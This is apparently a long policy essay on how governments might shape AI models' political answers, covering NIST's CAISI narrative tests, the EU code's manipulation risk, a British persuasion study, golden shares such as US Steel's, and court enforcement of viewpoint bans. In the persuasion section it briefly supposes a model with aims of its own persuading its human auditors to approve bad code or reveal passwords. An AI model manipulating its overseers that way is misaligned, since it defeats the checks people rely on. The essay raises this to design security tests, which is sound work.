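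CAISI later ran an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the score as the average percentage of party talking points that the model's answers align with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. These scores can't be compared with the earlier DeepSeek scores because CAISI had added questions and talking points.

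NIST treats a high score as a sign of censorship, but a model could also repeat a talking point because it is common in the Chinese text the model learned from. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a peer-reviewed audit of four leading models, discusses both biased data and deliberate guardrails as possible causes. It found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly, which a simple theory of state loyalty would not predict.

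Such a test is reasonable on security grounds. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) describes the model as covertly censoring and manipulating information under Chinese law, and users who don't know this can't allow for it. CAISI also had instructions to run such tests, since Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for checking Chinese models' alignment with state narratives, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes. CAISI only published its results and did not order DeepSeek to change any answers.

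The danger is that an official could easily replace the list of Chinese talking points with a list of "woke" or "MAGA" ones and score any American model with the same procedure. CAISI had already run the original version on four American models for comparison. NIST's summary gives no score for agreement with the US government's own talking points. American labs are protected because CAISI's instructions concern malign influence from adversaries' systems. That limit depends on who built the model, and deleting the word "adversaries'" from the instructions would remove it.

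The Senate Commerce Committee accused the cybersecurity agency CISA of this kind of expansion. Someone responsible for defending elections could regard false claims about elections as an attack on them, then extend that reasoning to almost any political claim. A statute could guard against this by limiting narrative tests to models whose developers a foreign government can legally compel, and by letting officials publish the results but not base orders on them.

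### Europe's open list

The EU code goes further than Britain or the United States by naming influence over beliefs as a risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

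The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at either large numbers of people or people who make important decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Because persuasion is included alongside deception, the definition depends heavily on what counts as "distortion". A campaign chatbot that gives a million voters true and well-chosen reasons to oppose a tax is persuading a large population, but the finance minister and the opposition would disagree about whether it is distorting the voters' beliefs.

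Elsewhere the code asks developers to consider risks from "false content", and it names misinformation and discriminatory bias among the tendencies that could create a systemic risk. These lists are open-ended, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum that others may add to. A European official could therefore raise almost any political answer with a lab and stay within the code's wording.

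That is a real weakness if the aim is to keep officials away from content, but the EU did not have that aim. The code is supposed to protect fundamental rights and democracy as well as safety. It also names risks to freedom of expression, and a lab could cite those risks against an official who wanted something suppressed. Developers write their own test scenarios and decide what level of risk is acceptable, then report to the Commission's AI Office before release. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that talks in 2026 considered how to make the manipulation scenarios realistic.

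Some Europeans want the rules to cover more political uses of AI. European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomes the reference to harmful manipulation but objects that the AI Act treats election-related systems as high-risk only if someone intended them to influence an election, which is hard to prove for a tool with many uses. The complaint is fair, but a rule that did not require intent would also cover a general chatbot that a voter asks about a candidate.

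### Is persuasion a security matter?

The best evidence on how much to worry about models' persuasiveness is the British persuasion study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model or a person arguing for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

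The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did. The models beat the debaters by another 4.6 points.

Volume seems to explain most of the difference. Models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate.

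The models' influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, though the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. The researchers paid participants to hold a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and they did not measure votes. Few voters will give a campaign's chatbot that much attention, although many already talk to a general-purpose assistant for longer.

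Hackenburg and colleagues give two reasons that bear on security. People who run scams or covert influence campaigns would no longer need many skilled workers, and a model with aims of its own could use persuasion on the humans auditing it. An overseer can test for both without involving politics. For example, an evaluator could measure how often a model persuades a volunteer to reveal a password or a reviewer to approve code they should reject. In each case, the harm is the theft or the bypassed control, and persuasion is only the means.

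Persuasion about policy causes no separate harm of that kind. When a model convinces someone to support rent control, the only result is that the person supports rent control. People may still dislike a few companies' products doing this better than any person can. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt political contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for. But giving an official authority over the models' persuasion would give the same power to someone who works for one of the contestants.

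### A sample clause

The examples suggest three conditions for an order: a harm that someone can measure, a threshold fixed in advance, and a finding that does not depend on which side the model seems to favour. A clause might read:

> The Agency may order a developer to act only if it finds in writing that (a) a model, or a failure to secure it, creates a measured risk of a harm listed in this Act; (b) the risk exceeds a threshold the Agency published before testing began; and (c) the finding would be the same if the political positions in the model's answers, and the political identities of the people affected, were reversed. An order must state the result the developer has to achieve. It may not specify what position a model takes on a question of politics, history or social policy, or how much weight it gives any position.

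The listed harms would be theft or sabotage of model weights, intrusion into computer systems, mass-casualty weapons, and loss of control over a model. Condition (b) stops an official from testing a model first and then choosing a threshold that it fails.

An evaluator can often test condition (c) directly. She writes each test request twice, with the parties or causes exchanged, and measures how often the model produces the harmful result in each version. Suppose a model helps with 6% of attempts to break into one party's computers and 1% of attempts on the other's, and a model fails if its rate exceeds 2%. If the agency looks only at attacks on the ruling party, whether this model fails will depend on which party is in power. If the agency uses the higher of the two rates, the model fails, as it should, whichever party is in power.

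CAISI's narrative test could not support an order under this clause. It measures agreement with one government's talking points, so a model that repeated another government's just as closely could score zero. The jailbreaking and hijacking results could support an order if the malicious requests led to a listed harm.

### Four orders

**An order to stop a transfer of weights abroad** easily passes. The harm is on the list, the threshold can be a single complete copy leaving approved control, and the model's politics are irrelevant. But the clause restricts only the agency's findings, not its choice of which labs to investigate. If two labs keep weights in foreign data centres and the agency investigates only the one whose model annoys the president, its finding will still be accurate. The agency would need a separate duty to record why it opened each case and to treat similar labs alike.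 The order should also cover only weights, not foreign users' access, since the export-control directive of June 2026 cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models that they had no power to copy.

An order to refuse pathogen protocols can pass if it sets a result, such as a maximum rate at which testers extract working instructions. It becomes dangerous if an official describes the subject too broadly. A model that refuses everything about engineered viruses will also refuse to discuss politically contested questions, such as whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory or whether governments should fund risky virus research. Swapping the parties in the test requests would not reveal this, because the model would refuse everyone equally. The agency should therefore also measure the share of legitimate questions near the subject that the model refuses, and withdraw or narrow an order that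 raises this share substantially.

**Cut persuasive power on voting.** This fails under the clause as drafted, because a changed vote is not a listed harm. If Congress added it, the agency could write a standard that is neutral on paper. It could set the threshold at the performance of elite human debaters, test every position together with its opposite, and use the higher result. It could also accept a cap on the length and speed of replies as a remedy. In the British study, such a cap removed the models' advantage over coached debaters without changing what the models argued for.

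The cap would still work badly. People who already agree with a position can't move much further toward it, so a model may score as more persuasive when it argues for the less popular side, even if it argues both sides equally well. A lab could also meet the threshold by refusing to argue for positions that test badly, which might mostly belong to one party. The cap also has drawbacks for ordinary users, since participants who talked to the slowed-down model reported learning less.

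The deeper problem is that a rule can treat left and right equally and still favor the government over the opposition. Ministers can use press conferences and public budgets to persuade people, while a new party or a small campaign might have little more than a chatbot. Reversing the model's politics would not reveal this bias, because it benefits whoever holds office. Voting should probably be left off the list, and fraud and the manipulation of overseers should be treated as forms of intrusion and loss of control.

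**Delaying a release for an "accuracy" review** fails all three conditions. Inaccuracy in general is not a listed harm, nobody has published a threshold, and a reviewer's finding on a contested question will depend on what he believes. An official might argue that persuasive falsehoods are a security risk and that accuracy is the remedy. The persuasion study offers little support for this, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changing people's minds. The official might also cite the FTC's proposed statement, which treats ideological steering as deception of customers, but that is a consumer protection theory and gives a security agency no reason to delay a model.

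Some accuracy tests do concern security. If a model that monitors a lab's network misses an intruder, a thief can reach the weights, and an agency could measure how often the model misses intruders. The clause would allow an order in that case because of the theft, so it would not need the word "accuracy" to cover it.

The clause also forbids some true findings. Swapping the positions in a model's answers can turn a true answer into a false one, such as the denial of a documented massacre. During a security test, an evaluator might discover that a lab has deliberately trained its model to lie about one candidate's record. She could not use the agency's powers to stop it, even if she had seen the instructions. A consumer agency might have a case if the lab had advertised the model as neutral. Outsiders could still catch the false answers by asking the model, but that might take months, possibly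 until after the election.

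## Whether a government special share can be limited to security

A statute that restricts an agency's orders does not restrict the government as a shareholder, because a shareholder can influence a company through votes and directors without issuing orders. The threat a government stake poses to a model's political answers therefore depends on the rights attached to the stake. Some supporters of public ownership want the government to have full ownership rights because they want the public to direct AI.

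### Public ownership as public direction

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that a 5% annual dividend from the fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

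A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public and push for policies that help it. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal representation on each company's board.

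American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that the companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares, which would increase the total number of shares. If a company has 100 shares and issues 50 more to the fund, the public owns a third of it. The company would have to issue 100 new shares for the public to own half. A shareholder with a third of the votes can often be outvoted, while one with half can block anything that needs a majority.

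The bill has a stronger case than its critics usually admit. Someone has to decide which questions a model treats as settled or open, and a few executives now do so without a public vote. Sanders argues that these systems depend on the knowledge and creative work of millions of people, who should be able to slow the technology down. If a lab let advertisers influence its model's answers, an owner with enough votes could replace the directors who allowed it, while a regulator limited to a closed list of dangers could do nothing.

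The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would go further. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two labs into government agencies if investors lose faith in them. Research would work as it does at a national laboratory, under congressional oversight. Local or regional public bodies would run the computing, much as they run electricity and water utilities. The models would be open and "aligned to democratic values rather than corporate profits", and would never promote a brand for money.

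Under either plan, a ban on viewpoint directives would defeat much of the purpose. A commission that pushes companies towards policies that help Americans may have to decide whether a chatbot that argues against the minimum wage is helping them. An agency that aligns a model to democratic values has to say what those values are. Senator Sanders's safeguards govern who makes such choices, and they make it harder for one party to take over the commission. But a list drawn up by the two main parties offers little protection to opinions that both dislike. If the government chose most of a lab's directors, a court might also treat the lab as part of the state, and the First Amendment would then apply to the lab's own choices about speech.

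Schneier and his co-author mention that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs. A public lab that competed with private ones would let a government offer a model with values it could defend to voters, while people who disagreed could use another. That seems a better way to get most of what Schneier and his co-author want than converting OpenAI and Anthropic, which would remove two of the leading alternatives.

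Neither plan is close to becoming law. Roll Call described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the bill does not appear to have advanced. Schneier's plan depends on a market collapse that hasn't happened.

### OpenAI's offer and the Intel stake

OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would be much smaller. Avcioglu's *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (2026) reports that one government investment vehicle would hold it along with equal stakes in other leading labs, though it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google and Meta would agree. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* compares the idea to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests state wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend.

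Trump had already welcomed the general idea in June, saying that a public partnership in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). But the talks were very preliminary when the offer became public in July, no agreement appears to have followed, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael spoke against government stakes in September. Congress would probably have to approve a stake. American Action Forum's *AI* lists what the law would need to settle, including which agency holds the shares and how it may sell them.

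Even without votes, the government would have money at stake when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes. The government was making such a decision when OpenAI's offer of stock became public. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win favour. A company willing to offer stock to please officials might also make its chatbot friendlier to them, which would cost less.

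The usual model for a passive government stake is the one in Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025 the government bought about 10% of Intel's common stock for $8.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking. The stake comes with no board seat. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios, though other chip stocks had also done well. Such a stake seems a good way to share profits, but it would not protect a lab's model weights, because a passive investor cannot stop a careless transfer or the sale of the company.

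A special share does the reverse. It can give the government a few vetoes without any claim on profits or any general vote.

| Arrangement | Government's holding | Votes and directors | Route to the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | Full votes; equal board representation in his op-ed | Direct, through the board |
| Schneier plan | The whole lab | Public management | Direct, and intended |
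| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Not settled in the reported terms | Mainly through the government's financial interest |
| Intel | About 10% | Passive, no board seat | Mainly through the government's financial interest |
| Special share | One share | Listed vetoes, sometimes a director | Through whatever the company needs consent to do |

### How the US Steel share works

To create a special share, a company amends its charter, the legal document that sets out the powers of its directors and shareholders. The amendment creates a separate class with a single share, which goes to the government, and lists the decisions that need the government's consent. The government can block those decisions but cannot propose its own. Each consent right can have its own end date, and the share can remain in place after they have all expired.

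The leading American example is the special share the government received when Nippon Steel bought US Steel for nearly $15 billion, in a deal that closed on 18 June 2025. In the White House order *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, Trump prohibited the purchase unless the companies signed a national security agreement and kept to it. The share, which was also a condition of approval, cannot be transferred and carries no dividends and no other votes, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

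S&P Global (2025), Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) and a June report in Fortune (2025) between them describe most of the list. Without consent, US Steel may not:

- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad;
- reduce or delay the nearly $11 billion of investment that Nippon Steel promised by 2028;
- close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or its other plants before 18 June 2035, with exceptions for temporary idling;
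- cut employees' base salaries through 2030;
- move production or jobs out of the United States;
- buy an American competitor;
- make material changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel, with some exceptions.

This list is closed, but it is not limited to security. The veto on plant closures has a defence purpose, because a country may need steel mills in wartime. The clause on the company's name has no such purpose, and the salary clause looks like a promise to voters in Pennsylvania. Officials can stay within a closed list and still use it for politics if politicians chose the items.

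Stranger still, the charter requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump" or his designee while he is president, according to Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*. At other times, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold that power. Stephen Heifetz, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment, told S&P Global that this may make little practical difference, since those departments answer to the president anyway. He is probably right about a steelmaker, but an AI lab's model regularly answers questions about the president, and a president who holds the veto could take offence at an answer about himself.

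The government may also appoint what US Steel and Nippon Steel called an independent director. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the seat to David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer who may be independent of Nippon Steel but works for the administration. Trump also let William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department, exercise the consent rights.

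In the letter, Trump described the share as giving him "the ability to oversee U.S. Steel's activities", which is much broader than a right to refuse certain decisions. Bauerle Danzman reports that he had earlier claimed it gave him "total control" over the relevant decisions. Outsiders can only partly check such claims against the charter, because the national security agreement behind it is not public, according to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*.

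It is also partly unclear when the rights end. Several have end dates, but The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With “Golden Share”* describes the share itself as perpetual. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that any act the company takes without a required consent is void from the start. This penalty is severe because a buyer or lender who relied on the act could find that it never had legal effect.

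### The Granite City plant

The administration used the share within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City and concentrate the work at plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. Granite City had not made its own steel since 2023, when the company idled the last blast furnace there. The plant's roughly 800 workers would keep their jobs and pay, according to WTTW News' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025).

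Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then telephoned US Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt. According to Fortune (2025), Lutnick told him that he would not allow operations to stop and that Trump would use his golden share authority. US Steel reversed its decision on 19 September, and the White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of" the share. The Japan Times (2025) reported instead that Lutnick said Trump was already invoking the share.

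Lutnick's threat seems to have been within the government's listed rights, though no court heard the dispute. The charter forbids idling Granite City before June 2027, and most people would call a plant that processes no slabs idle even if its workers are still paid. Lutnick called the plan to pay them "nonsense". The company could have replied that the plant was not idle because it was being maintained and its staff were being paid, or that the exception for temporary idling applied. The dispute ended with a phone call, and the company said only that it had wanted flexibility.

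The share may not fully explain the outcome. United Steelworkers (2025), the workers' union, pointed to its own pressure on the company, its appeals to political leaders and a planned rally. In December, U.S. Steel announced it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City and attributed the decision to customer demand.

For an AI lab, how officials used the list matters more than its wording. Lutnick did not have to cite a clause or refuse in writing. An official who can stop a corporate decision by phone can also use the call to raise other subjects.

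### R Street's objection

R Street argues that even a small government holding becomes a means of control, and asks whether a lab's outputs would "bend to the whim of the executive branch". Its closest precedent is Renault, whose board wanted in 2015 to keep one vote per share. A French law gave long-term shareholders double votes unless the company opted out. The government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake from 15% to almost 20%, then used its votes to block the board's resolution to opt out. R Street calls Trump's intervention at US Steel "nearly identical".

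The French and Illinois cases involve different kinds of shares, and the difference matters for a lab. France bought ordinary shares, which carry a vote on every matter put to shareholders, and used them to secure more votes for itself. R Street's other main examples, Airbus and Deutsche Telekom, also involve governments with large ordinary shareholdings. A special share carries no general vote, and its holder cannot use the stock market to buy more influence. In Illinois, the administration threatened to use a veto that the company had accepted in writing three months earlier. R Street blurs this distinction by calling a 5% equity stake a "golden share".

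The best reply to R Street is only partly convincing. It is that the history R Street cites mostly counts against ordinary stakes, and that a list can keep a special share narrow. But R Street also worries about the government being both regulator and shareholder, and a short list does not solve that problem.

### European limits on special shares

European governments have used special shares for much longer. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, traces them to the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s, especially in Britain under Margaret Thatcher. The state sold utilities, telephone companies and defence firms but often kept one share with unusual powers, such as a veto over mergers. Britain still holds a special share in the arms company BAE Systems, and Brazil has one in the aircraft maker Embraer that gives it vetoes over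 defence matters. These companies resemble an AI lab more than US Steel does, because they have secrets worth stealing. But their products don't talk to voters about political issues such as immigration, as an AI model can.

Special shares sit uneasily with the European Union's rules on the free movement of capital, because a government veto can put off investors from other member states. In *Commission v Belgium* (C-503/99), however, the European Court of Justice let Belgium keep special shares in two energy companies. Four features of the Belgian arrangement seem useful for a lab:

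- **Precise criteria.** The minister could intervene only over certain decisions about strategic assets, such as the pipelines, and only to protect energy policy.
- **Objection in place of approval.** The companies did not need permission first. The minister had to take the initiative and object.
- **Time limits.** He had to act within a strict deadline.
- **Court review.** He had to give formal reasons, which a court could examine.

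US Steel's charter does well on the first point because it names specific decisions, but badly on the second. The company must obtain written consent before it acts, so the holder can delay a decision by not replying. Published accounts of the charter mention no deadline for a reply and no required grounds for a refusal.

The Belgian approach needs one change for AI, a requirement that labs give notice before they move model weights. An objection afterwards would come too late, because stolen or exported weights can't be recalled in the way that a court can reverse the sale of a pipeline. The government could still safely object after a merger or a change of headquarters, as long as the lab kept its systems separate in the meantime.

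The European rule on capital also protects investors rather than speakers, so a special share could pass every test in the Belgian case while a minister quietly used it to make a lab soften its chatbot's answers. American law has no equivalent rule restraining the states or the federal government, so Congress would have to write these limits itself.

### A closed list for an AI lab

The list below covers only decisions that could expose a lab's weights or methods to theft or sabotage. The deadlines are illustrative.

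| Decision | Danger | Government's right |
|---|---|---|
| Selling control of the lab, or its weights, to a buyer that a foreign state controls | A rival state gets the weights and methods | Object within 30 days of notice |
| Moving a complete copy of unreleased weights outside approved facilities | Theft in transit or storage | Object within 5 working days of notice, before the move |
| Moving the main storage of weights abroad | Seizure or sabotage by another state | Object within 30 days of notice, before the move |
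| Winding up the lab | Creditors or departing staff take unprotected weights | Require secure storage or deletion |
| Removing these rules from the charter | The lab escapes the other four | Refuse consent |

The special share would omit several familiar rights. The government would not appoint a director, because a director attends every board discussion, including those about the model's answers to political questions. The share would also give the government no power over releases, training, system prompts, prices, salaries or the choice of chief executive. To act on a dangerous model, the government would have to use the separate process for orders, which relies on measured harms and published thresholds.

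The charter should also set rules for how the government uses these rights. An agency would hold the share, not a named politician. If the government did not respond by the deadline, it would be treated as having consented. Any objection would have to identify the item on the list and the evidence for the danger, and a court could quickly suspend it. The government could attach a condition to its consent, such as requiring the lab to encrypt the weights before a move, only if the condition reduced the danger it had named. The share would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Both the lab and Congress would have to agree to any change to the list, so that officials could not bargain for an extra right during a dispute.

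### How officials could trade a listed right

Suppose a lab wants to sell itself to a group that includes a foreign state's investment fund. The sale is on the list, and an official has a legitimate reason to examine it. He could approve it with a few conditions on who may enter the data centres. At a meeting, he mentions that the president has noticed how the lab's model describes the last election. The lab softens the model's answer about the election, and a week later he approves the sale on sound security grounds. The file contains only documents about security, and everything in them may be true.

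The lab's reasoning is easy to work out. Let *S* be what the sale is worth to it above its next best option. If the government objects, the lab wins in court with probability *q*, after a delay that costs it *D*. Ignoring legal fees, fighting is worth *q* × (*S* − *D*) on average. The lab therefore gains from any concession that secures approval and costs less than

*S* − *q* × (*S* − *D*).

If a sale is worth $2 billion, the lab has a 90% chance of winning and the delay would cost $300 million, then fighting is worth $1.53 billion on average. The lab would therefore gain from any concession that costs less than $470 million. If the European safeguards raised the chance of winning to 95% through precise criteria and cut the cost of delay to $50 million through deadlines, that limit would fall to about $148 million. The lab would still gain by giving way, because rewriting a few paragraphs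 of a system prompt costs almost nothing.

Better procedure therefore helps most against demands that are expensive to meet, such as retraining a whole model, and least against those that cost little. To stop labs from trading inexpensive content changes for consent, a statute has to regulate their talks with officials. It could require officials to record every contact with the lab while a notice is pending, and it could void any promise about content made in exchange for consent, as US Steel's charter voids acts done without consent. Neither rule would apply to a lab that changed its model's answers before giving notice.

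Two features of the list limit the damage. A lab seldom sells itself or moves its main storage abroad, so officials would have few chances to bargain, whereas a right over releases would give them one every few months. A lab can also abandon a sale, which limits what it would concede for approval. Unreleased weights are an exception because a growing lab may move them often. The government could approve a set of facilities in advance so that routine transfers between them needed no notice.

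The value of a special share then depends on what it adds to existing law. The government can already review many foreign takeovers, and it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 without owning any stake in the company. A special share would add a right in the company's charter that could bind later owners, and it would cover a planned move or winding-up that other laws might miss. Congress could instead impose the same duties on every large lab by statute, which would avoid negotiating each charter separately. A special share makes more sense when a lab is already asking the government for something large, such as a rescue or permission for a foreign merger, and the likely alternative is an ordinary voting stake.

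## Whether bans on viewpoint orders can be enforced in court

Congress could ban officials from dictating which viewpoints AI models express. An official who gave approval in exchange for a softer answer from a model would then break the law, even if the official's written record cited only security reasons. The ban would work only to the extent that a lab could prove a violation in court, and the judge would have to rule before the lab's next release.

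### Coercion, persuasion and who may sue

The First Amendment already forbids some of this pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's financial regulator. It alleged that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she offered to go easy on unrelated violations at the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent letters urging banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of such clients. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment, because an official may not coerce a company into punishing speech on her behalf.

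An official may still try to persuade the company. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at her wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

The association won on the legal principle but lost the case in July 2025, when the federal appeals court in New York granted Vullo qualified immunity. This immunity protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal.

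Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users said that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. They could not trace particular removals to particular contacts with officials, since the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts.

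A chatbot user would probably have even more trouble. Labs retrain their models constantly, so she would have to show that an answer changed because of a government phone call rather than new training data. The lab knows about the call and could prove its own injury more easily. But a lab that has just made a minor concession to get its model released has little reason to sue over it.

### What a statute could add

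The constitutional rule forbids only coercion, so it may allow an official to ask a lab to change what its model says. A statute can forbid such requests too. Congress probably could not stop a president from complaining in public that a chatbot is biased, and it shouldn't try. But it can restrict what officials with access to a lab, or power over its releases, say to the lab in private.

If Congress protected a model's answers directly by statute, a lab would also not have to prove first that the First Amendment protects them. That question is unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the model's output was speech.

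Congress cannot let just anyone sue to enforce a ban on viewpoint orders. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that Congress cannot give a right to sue to someone who has suffered no concrete harm, so a clause letting "any user" sue would often fail. Congress could safely give the right to sue to the lab, an employee who lost her job for refusing to carry out a directive, and an outside evaluator who lost her access for reporting one. Including the employee matters most, because she may want to sue when the lab does not.

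Congress could also create a remedy. After *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), people generally cannot collect damages from a federal official who punishes them for speech unless a statute allows it. A ban could make the agency pay a fixed sum, which would avoid the immunity that protected Vullo. It could also shift the burden of proof, requiring the agency to explain an order that came soon after a request about content.

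### Bans for broadcasters and schools

Two existing bans have few of these features. Section 326 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 326) denies the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) "the power of censorship" over broadcasts and bars any Commission "regulation or condition" that interferes with free speech. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court read this as forbidding the FCC from editing programmes in advance but allowing it to review their content after broadcast. The FCC can therefore count a broadcast against a station when the station seeks to renew its licence.

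The section also does not cover informal pressure. In the 1970s the FCC's chairman pressed the television networks to keep early evening programmes suitable for families. A federal judge found that he had violated the First Amendment, but in 1979 an appeals court set the judgment aside because the FCC should have considered the complaint first. After about four years in court, the writers who sued had to take their complaint to the FCC itself.

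In September 2025 the FCC's current chairman, Brendan Carr, attacked remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said on a podcast that companies could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours two large owners of local stations dropped Kimmel's show and ABC suspended it. One of the station owners, Nexstar, needed the FCC's approval for a merger. ABC brought the show back within a week, and Carr denied threatening anyone's licence. The FCC had issued no regulation or condition, so a court had very little to review under Section 326. The same statute was in force the following year, when the threats Thierer describes over coverage of the Iran war were made.

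The ban for schools has done better in court. The General Education Provisions Act (20 U.S.C. 1232a) says that no federal education programme "shall be construed to authorize" federal control over a school's curriculum. It is a rule for reading other laws, and it does not specify who can sue or set a penalty. But a school or union can use it to argue that an agency's written policy exceeds the agency's powers.

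The Education Department sent schools such a policy on 14 February 2025, in a letter that threatened their federal funding over diversity programmes and criticised teaching about systemic racism. Teachers' unions sued, citing the curriculum ban among other grounds, and federal judges blocked enforcement on 24 April. A Maryland judge struck the letter down in August, and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026. It is hard to say how much the curriculum ban contributed, because the unions also had free speech claims and a strong argument that the department had skipped the required procedure.

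The unions had a document, which Kimmel's network lacked. They were also willing to sue, while the companies that Carr regulates never did. Congress wrote a similar ban on federal control of public broadcasting but still withdrew the broadcasters' funding in 2025.

### Bank examiners and "reputation risk"

Banking is the closest test of what happens when officials work inside a company. Examiners in the largest American banks see confidential records, and their ratings affect whether a bank may merge or expand. A bank generally may not publish what examiners tell it, because the law treats this as the regulator's confidential information. If a government monitor at an AI lab had the same privilege, the lab could not even tell a reporter that the monitor had asked about abortion.

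In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for suspected fraudsters. Payday lenders, which operate legally in many states, said that examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) used "reputation risk" to push banks into dropping them. The lenders sued in 2014. A judge refused them an injunction in 2017 because their evidence did not establish a campaign that had caused them to lose their accounts, and the FDIC settled in 2019. The lenders' problem was similar to the one in *Murthy*, since they had to prove why the banks had closed their accounts when it was the banks that knew the reasons.

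Cryptocurrency companies made a similar complaint about regulators' conduct in 2022 and 2023, and they had better evidence. The FDIC had written to banks asking them to pause or limit crypto business, and the letters became public after a lawsuit over access to government records. Crypto firms were collapsing at the time, so the regulator had a legitimate reason to worry. A legitimate reason makes such cases hard for the customer, who has to prove that the examiner's real concern was something else.

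Regulators have since tried to remove the excuse of reputation risk. In 2025 the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said they would stop using it in supervision. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Comptroller proposed a binding rule that would forbid examiners from requiring, instructing or *encouraging* a bank to close an account because of the customer's political views or lawful speech. The proposed definition of reputation risk would apply whatever the regulator called the risk.

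Both features would suit a ban for AI labs. The word "encourage" covers polite requests, which the First Amendment may allow, and the definition stops an examiner from raising the same objection under another name. The examiner could still claim that an account posed a money-laundering risk, and someone would have to prove that this wasn't the real reason.

The banking changes also came with pressure in the other direction, as Trump ordered regulators in August 2025 to look for banks that had dropped customers for political or religious reasons and to consider penalties. People who think banks had treated conservatives unfairly will see this as enforcing neutrality. But carrying out the order requires officials to examine why a bank refused particular customers, which gives them a new reason to look at politics. A ban for AI labs could have the same effect if the agency enforcing it began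 to search for signs that a lab had yielded to the previous administration.

### Reviewing a security decision

Courts are most cautious when the government says that national security is at stake. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. The foreign-investment statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure, and that the government had to give it notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not decide whether the wind farms threatened national security.

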